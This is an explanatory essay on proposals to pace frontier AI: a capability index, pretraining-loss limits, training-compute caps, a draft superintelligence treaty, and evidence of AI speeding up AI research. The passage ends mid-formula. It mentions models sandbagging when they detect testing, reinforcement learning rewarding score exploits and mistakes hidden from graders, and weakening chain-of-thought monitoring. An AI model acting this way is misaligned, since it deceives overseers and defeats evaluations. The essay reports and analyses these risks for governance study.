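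Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests, or benchmarks, into a single scale. The research organisation borrowed the method, called item response theory, from the designers of school exams. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. Take a test with a difficulty of 140 and an s of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should get about 27 per cent, and one with a capability of 150 about 73 per cent. In practice nobody knows C, D or s in advance, so a computer adjusts all of them together until the formula reproduces the real scores as closely as possible.

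Two models can be compared without having taken all the same tests. For example, if an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links the two models, and through them the easy and hard tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference note on the method, explains that the index can therefore estimate a model's score from whatever test results are available. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

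On this scale, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) about 154. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The index therefore covers improvements from any stage of training, which is the most important requirement for a limit on quality.

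It would still be awkward as a legal ceiling. The estimates are imprecise, especially for older models. The plausible range for the first GPT-4 is 115 to 133. Scores also depend on how long the tester lets a model reason. Above all, a company gets the score only after building the model, and a ban on high scores would give it a reason to test less thoroughly. A model that detects that it is being tested might also perform below its ability. The supply of hard tests is another problem. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

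Equal steps on a scale may not be equal gains. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters little for a fixed ceiling, which only requires that better models score higher, but it matters a great deal for a rule about the speed of progress, such as a maximum number of points a year.

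### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Mathematicians call this quantity cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Here are made-up probabilities from two models, counting each word as one token and starting after "I":

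| Word to predict | Model A's probability | −ln p | Model B's probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.1 | | 1.5 |

Model B assigned the sentence a higher probability, so it has the lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. The perplexity is about 7.9 for model A and 4.6 for model B. Model A's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among roughly eight equally likely words.

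OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished computer code, which is more predictable than conversation. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent (e^−0.99 ≈ 0.37). GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 corresponds to 40 per cent. The difference looks small because the loss is an average over all tokens, including the many that any competent model already predicts, on which a better model gains little.

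### The "common limits" proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures in a post on 22 November 2026, along with figures for the other models in a series of thirteen. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, the post was at least partly a response to the news two days earlier that an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

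Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program that can guess most of a text needs to store only the parts it guesses wrong. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, a fall in loss, the measure of prediction error, is a warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. This would be true even if AI systems were doing most of the research.

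A model's loss would give only a vague warning of new abilities. According to Pachocki's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone. They would then move on to the next limit. One example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become less reliable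 as models improve. In the post, Pachocki did not set a value for the first limit or name anyone to judge compliance, and OpenAI employees said soon afterwards that the idea was not yet a specific proposal.

The speed of recent progress affects how soon such a limit would bind. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

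That steep line is based on few models, and the size of the change depends on how one draws it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small.

In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a less alarming explanation: the sudden fall may be a backlog clearing, in which case the steep rate would not last. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Anthropic's data give this explanation some support, because its loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly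 flat. But METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, and a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain that.

### Gains that loss does not register

Epoch's index shows no matching acceleration in early 2026. It had already accelerated in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the user nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came only from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both.

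METR researchers suggested a related explanation on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use a long output, for instance to reason through a problem. Using long outputs better can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have gained mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026, so that test scores rose fairly steadily. Techkoll notes that METR presented this as a hypothesis that had received less review than its usual research.

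Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had replied to Pachocki the day before. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, Kaplan saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing how they train their models or format the test, and capping it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

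Kaplan's evidence for the effect of reinforcement learning is a comparison of OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from an internal version of the Epoch index that includes many of Anthropic's private tests. *Epoch AI*, another reference note, warns that these scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. But the public scores, in the last column, show almost the same pattern.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch's public index |
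|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. If developers had agreed in 2024 never to go below a loss (text-prediction error) of 0.90, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose by less, from 130 to 133 to 140.

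Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. On Epoch's public index, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 152. A cap on loss near GPT-4's level would therefore have missed most of the progress of those years.

Defenders of a loss limit can answer that reinforcement learning needs a good base model. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge, and later training as teaching the model to use it. If so, gains from reinforcement learning on a frozen base model should eventually run out, and the limit would start to restrict capability. Nobody knows when that would happen. OpenAI went nearly three years without much better pretraining, and today's models start from a stronger base.

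A shift towards reinforcement learning might also make models harder to trust, because this training can reward a model for exploiting a flaw in the scoring or hiding a mistake from the grader. Kaplan said only that it "may be a more dangerous path", and how much more dangerous is not yet known.

### Comparing companies and preventing cheating

The companies' published losses are not comparable, partly because each company uses a different tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a piece of code 1,000 characters long, and each has a total loss of 90 units on it. Published loss is the average per token, so if one model's tokenizer splits the code into 100 tokens and the other's into 125, their losses are 0.90 and 0.72. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens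 per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear much closer to a common limit that didn't adjust for this. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is not hard, and they are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by characters instead of tokens gives 0.09 for both models.

Differences in the test text are harder to correct. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and one company's code may be more repetitive and so easier to predict. Loss on one kind of text also doesn't reliably predict loss on another, which is why Smith, Richardson, Dodge and their colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a set of tests covering 546 kinds of English text and code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a competent third party could fairly easily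 assemble a shared test for all the leading companies. Until then, each company would report its own figure on its own text.

Companies normally want a model to look better than it is, but under a limit they would want it to look worse, which can be very easy to arrange. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. A less extreme trick would be to cut the probability of every real token by a fifth and give the freed probability to a token that never occurs. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, but its loss would rise by 0.22, for example from 0.70 to 0.92, which is slightly worse than GPT-4. Perplexity can mislead even when nobody cheats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically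 that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

An auditor who could examine the model would catch either trick quickly. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data and, if necessary, train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to adopt an unusual tokenizer. Manheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, and Kaplan suggested that regulatory scrutiny might deter manipulation, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

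### What a given loss means

Nobody knows what a model with a loss of 0.69 will be able to do until someone trains it, whereas an admiral in 1922 had a fair idea of what a 35,000-ton battleship could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki listed this gap between loss and practical tests among the proposal's weaknesses, and added that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Loss cannot fall to zero because text contains some real unpredictability, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. Without knowing how low loss can go, one cannot say how much room for improvement lies beyond a given limit.

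Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about either problem, because both affect only where to put the limit. They think developers should slow down now, whatever abilities come next, because security and methods of control are already inadequate. That reply will satisfy people who share their view of the danger, but a loss figure would be little help to a government that wanted to stop one particular ability and allow the rest.

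### An incomplete limit or a broader set of measures

A simple version of the idea is a promise not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. The AI Futures Project judged this good but worse than other ways of slowing development. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current base models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build still more capable systems even with the promise in place. They also expect companies to build up an overhang of better pretraining methods that they have discovered but are not yet allowed to use. They still support the proposal because it would provide some extra time and create a standard that the industry could extend, ideally by also limiting the search for better methods.

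Commenting on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that restricting which models a company may create is the wrong approach altogether, since thieves could take the unused methods and suddenly end the slowdown. He would rather restrict the compute that companies use for research.

A common ceiling on loss would at least bind the right companies first, namely the developers with the best pretraining, while those behind could keep improving until they reached it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does the opposite, restricting states without nuclear weapons more tightly than those that already had them. A leader that accepted the ceiling would give up part of its advantage, though only in pretraining, and could try to win it back through reinforcement learning.

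Kaplan instead proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers and keep working with outside evaluators. Overall capability would include gains from reinforcement learning, and the other two measures are closer than loss to what people fear. Kaplan did not set a ceiling for any of the three, and all are harder to measure precisely than loss. Outsiders would also need access to information inside the companies. When METR estimated how far AI had accelerated research at Anthropic, the company restricted what METR could examine and publish.

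## Caps on training compute

All three measures Kaplan proposes require outsiders to test a company's models or study how its staff work. Measuring training compute requires less access, so many proposals to restrain frontier developers rely on a training compute cap, which forbids anyone from training a model with more than a stated number of operations.

A cap limits how much computing can go into any one model. A reporting threshold, like those in European, Californian and New York law, allows larger runs but attaches duties to them. A limit on how many chips a company may own slows all of its computing but does not cap the size of a run. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a company limited to 50,000 chips can still complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about nineteen months. A company with a million chips and a cap of 10²⁶ operations can finish the largest permitted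 run in three days, and could do more than a hundred of them in a year.

A cap also needs a rule for which compute counts toward a model's total. Developers can resume training an old model, and if each resumption counted separately, a company could use any amount of compute over several runs. The total therefore has to include all training since the model's parameters were random, including reinforcement learning. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to handle because it passes on part of the large model's ability with little compute. If the large model was trained before the cap took effect, a limit on new runs cannot undo that training.

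### The argument for a cap

The argument for caps is that capability depends on training compute, which is visible and scarce, so a government can limit capability by limiting compute.

The claim about visibility and scarcity is easier to defend. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that large runs need huge numbers of advanced chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can track, and that only a few rich companies can pay for such runs. Rules based on compute therefore do not apply to ordinary users and small firms.

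Supporters of caps can cite scaling laws as evidence of the link between compute and capability. According to these laws, a model's loss falls predictably as developers add compute and data, and they have been accurate enough for companies to stake billions of dollars on them. But they describe the effect of adding compute while methods stay the same, and developers under a cap could still improve their methods. Whether a cap limits capability depends on how much developers can gain from better methods without more compute.

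### Better methods under a fixed cap

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they used the method behind Epoch's capability index to place 179 models on a single scale, based on the models' results on 38 tests. They estimated that compute efficiency rises about sixfold a year, compared with about threefold in earlier work. Part of the difference may be that the earlier estimate was based on how well models predict text, while test scores also reflect improvements from later training.

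If methods improve by a factor g each year, a run of C operations after t years is worth C × gᵗ in today's terms. To hold effective compute still, the cap must fall to C ÷ gᵗ. For a cap of 10²⁶ and sixfold gains:

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a fixed cap allows, in today's terms | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Cap needed to hold effective compute still | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
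| Chips that can reach the falling cap in 90 days | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |

The last row uses the same chips as before. To keep the frontier where it is, a regulator would start by watching a few enormous data centres, but after two years would have to find every cluster of 900 chips. The regulator would also need to know the true rate of improvement. If it is threefold a year, the right cap after two years is 1.1 × 10²⁵, four times the figure in the table. The companies know more about that rate than anyone else, but they would benefit from the higher cap.

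A cap fixed at the size of the largest current training run would still slow the frontier noticeably, though it wouldn't stop it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If methods also improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year without a cap and sixfold with one. Capped growth would then take 1.8 years to reach what uncapped growth reaches in one (log 24.6 ÷ log 6). A model due in one year would arrive nine or ten months late, and a model due in two years about nineteen months late. If methods improve only threefold a year, the delays would be about fifteen months and two and a half years.

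Meanwhile, companies would keep buying chips that they could not combine into a larger run, creating another overhang. If the cap ended after two years, they could immediately multiply the size of their runs and apply two years of better methods. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem, and that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. An overhang also does no damage if governments never lift the limit or lift it slowly.

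These estimates of the delay assume that the cap starts at the size of the training runs developers want to do. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. By this account, algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. A cap of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for extra scrutiny in a now-revoked 2023 American executive order, would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

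The disclosure worried people who had hoped to govern AI by monitoring large clusters. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls it really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and adds that the Anthropic figure includes reinforcement learning. One proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If strong models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, that assumption fails sooner.

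Another participant in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, found it less alarming, because "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that methods which became available later in 2026 cut the compute needed by roughly a factor of three. If both guesses are right, training an equally good model today would still take a large, visible run of about 10²⁶ operations. But a cap of 10²⁶ would then have delayed a model of that quality only until the new methods arrived, probably by less than a year.

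A common cap would affect leaders and followers differently. A follower whose methods are a year behind gets from 10²⁶ operations what the leader gets from 1.7 × 10²⁵. Without a cap, a well-funded follower can close that gap by using six times as much compute. A cap rules this out, so the follower has to find or copy the leader's methods. The cap therefore stops the leader from improving through scale alone, but it also protects the leader's advantage in methods for as long as it can keep them secret.

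### How far better methods depend on scale

Some of the most important improvements in method save different proportions of compute in runs of different sizes, whereas the arithmetic so far uses the same proportion for every run. Gundlach and colleagues began with an estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year, and tried to trace where the gain came from. They trained small models with modern components replaced by older ones and measured how much more compute these models needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with estimates from other research added, the total at small scale was less than 100-fold.

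Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. LSTMs, which many language models used before 2017, read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Transformers, on which today's models are based, can relate any token in a passage directly to any other. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Developers also learned to balance the number of parameters against the amount of data, which multiplied the gain by a further 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

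This evidence helps the case for caps, particularly low ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might multiply effective compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Moving from the larger run to the smaller would then cut effective compute by a factor of about 360,000, although the number of operations falls by a factor of only 100,000.

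A low cap could also make new methods harder to find, since a developer barred from training large models cannot learn which ideas work in them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from growing compute, more than from a steady supply of inventions. In that case, part of the sixfold annual gain would disappear once compute stopped growing, and the table above would overstate how fast a cap loses its effect.

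This argument has limits. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation. A cap at today's scale also leaves developers every method that already works there. Anthropic's models kept improving in 2026 although most of them stayed below 10²⁶ operations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that methods stop improving unless runs get bigger. (The company may have used much more compute on experiments than on any single model, and a cap would not limit that.) Davidson, who asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware, argues that dependence on scale would probably slow this only a little, because companies most likely measure their algorithmic progress every few months, between runs of similar size. A cap near 10²⁶ would therefore probably slow the search for better methods only a little. One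 near 10²⁴ would slow it more, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

A compute cap has a clear advantage over a limit on pretraining loss because it can include reinforcement learning. Compute that a developer moved from pretraining to later training would still count toward the total.

A cap on training compute would still let a developer choose the most productive mix of training methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 appears in METR's time horizons as well as in Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the time horizons began to grow about 40 per cent faster that October. Under a cap, a company would look for more ways like this to get a much better model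 by using the same number of operations differently.

A cap on training compute doesn't cover the compute a model uses while answering. By a common approximation, a model with N active parameters needs about 2 × N operations for each token it produces. A model with 100 billion active parameters would therefore use about 10²⁰ operations to produce 500 million tokens of reasoning, the length of several thousand books, on a single hard problem. That is one millionth of a 10²⁶ cap. A company could do this for thousands of problems without using nearly as much compute as a large training run. It could also keep the best answers and train its next model on them. The cap would then count only the operations used in training, unless it also included those used to produce the answers.

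Caputo saw capability gains from reasoning at the time of use as a threat to nearly every major law on frontier AI then in force or in draft. The European Union's threshold refers to the cumulative compute used to train a model, and regulators would have to interpret that wording very broadly to include compute used for reasoning after training. These gains might also let more companies reach the frontier, so regulators could no longer rely on knowing the few that mattered.

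Part of the essay is out of date. Caputo wrote it when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs and many researchers thought suitable text was running out. Pretraining has since recovered, but this does little to strengthen the case for caps, because Anthropic's pretraining gains came mostly from runs below 10²⁶ operations. The number of operations in a training run is a poor guide to progress, whether that progress comes from better pretraining or longer reasoning.

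### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most complete proposal based on a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers believe that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty to postpone artificial superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition and press every other country to join.

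The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These numbers are very low. When the draft appeared in November 2025, two freely available models a little behind the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, had already been trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft sets a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and because its authors think setting it too high could be fatal.

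To enforce the ceiling, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and gather them in monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips outside those sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At the rate used above, they would take about eighteen days to complete a run of 10²² operations and almost five years to complete one of 10²⁴. A hidden cluster within the chip limit could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold but would have trouble reaching the ceiling. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. Applications built for one purpose, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

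With only these rules, the draft would weaken as training became more efficient, as any fixed cap would. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate used for the draft, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 10²⁶ does today in a little over four years. If it grew sixfold each year, that would take about two years and seven months. The thresholds may already be out of date. After a year of sixfold gains, 10²⁴ operations would be equivalent to 6 × 10²⁴ in late 2025, slightly more than the training compute of either of the two models that the ceiling was meant to rule out.

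The chip limit weakens in the same way. With threefold annual gains, a limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they say monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

The draft therefore also prohibits research that would lead towards superintelligence or undermine the monitoring, a ban it describes as undesirable but necessary. Besides the steady annual gain, it warns of sudden jumps like the transformer, which it credits with a 7.2-fold compute saving, or about two years of ordinary progress. At the scale of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues put the saving nearer 77-fold. The draft also warns that a different approach to AI might need far less compute than current models, in which case limits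 on chips would hardly matter. In monitored runs, inspectors would allow only approved methods, and an unfamiliar one would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

These restrictions on research turn the draft's ceiling on training compute into a ceiling on capability, because with methods fixed, 10²⁴ operations always produce roughly the same model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, states that chip controls and research restrictions would each fail without the other. Around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, with a total of about 10²¹ operations. That is half the draft's chip limit and a tenth of its lower threshold, so researchers could have made those discoveries without permission unless the research itself was illegal. To learn which ideas work in large models, they would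 need bigger experiments, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

Ceilings on missile launchers failed because they didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States doubled its land-based missile warheads in about ten years without adding a launcher. Under a fixed compute cap, effective compute would double in less than five months if training efficiency rose sixfold a year. The draft's list of approved methods works like SALT II's limit on warheads per missile, since it restricts what a developer can get out of each permitted operation. But governments can see a missile test on radar, while a new training method may be a few lines of code, so the hardest problem the draft leaves them is how to check a ban on research.

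The draft treaty would restrain leading AI developers far more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained the nuclear powers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could not train a successor to any of their leading models. They could keep selling their current models and would be protected from new competitors, since no newcomer could legally train an equal model without a run above the ceiling. Chinese developers would remain some months behind for as long as the treaty lasted, which gives Beijing a reason to resist it. The paper proposing the treaty lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks, presumably because a lead is worth less when nobody can extend it.

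Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They say no government had the will to sign such a treaty in 2025, and they offer a staged version that starts with transparency. The treaty would leave chips intact, so a country that withdrew could quickly resume large training runs, whereas destroying the chips might force it to spend a decade rebuilding. Secret state projects might escape detection. Signatories would give up useful AI and could reveal secrets to inspectors, and governments might abuse some of the surveillance the treaty requires, though Scher and colleagues think unrestricted development is the greater danger to liberty.

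Their most serious doubt concerns models that already exist. The draft limits training but lets trained models run, which is safe only if no trained model is dangerous in use or able to do much of the work of AI research. They wanted governments to act before such a model appeared, because controlling what models do after training would require far more intrusive rules. They thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. A year later, companies already use their models for AI research, and capping the size of the next training run does not stop existing models from doing that work.

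## Limits on research compute and on using AI to build AI

A company barred from training a bigger model can still run experiments, collect better data and use its existing models to work on new ideas. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step of a long and costly search, in which companies test ideas at various scales, generate data and train models they never release. Several proposals would limit how much computing power a developer uses for this search, or which AI models may help with it.

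### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR staff studied Anthropic's research from the inside for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They looked at test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (roughly, those that software can grade) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

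The main public evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, the same scale Kaplan used to compare OpenAI's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

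Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older scores understate how fast it used to improve, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who saw only the public models could think progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued as before. The unreleased models make that view hard to maintain, but only Anthropic and the people it gives access to can examine them.

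Anthropic also had the right to redact the published assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, but it points to a difficulty with any limit on research, because the records that would show whether a leading developer had slowed down might also help the developers behind it catch up.

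*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the result. The acceleration might not extend to messier work that can't be graded automatically. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But it found no shortage of compute or data that would prevent further acceleration.

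The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. In early November, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

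Three months earlier, in August, Anthropic's public risk report had put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged the evidence in an earlier risk report inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". A company that decides for itself when it has reached a limit has some room to decide late, even if it is trying to be honest.

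### AI labour or research compute?

METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more. Cotra reasons that capability depends on methods as well as training compute, so if only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or roughly four- to ninefold. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research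 goes faster, so Cotra settles on about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Ryan Greenblatt, writing in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, had thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about compute. Tadepalli borrows a simple model from Greenblatt:

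progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

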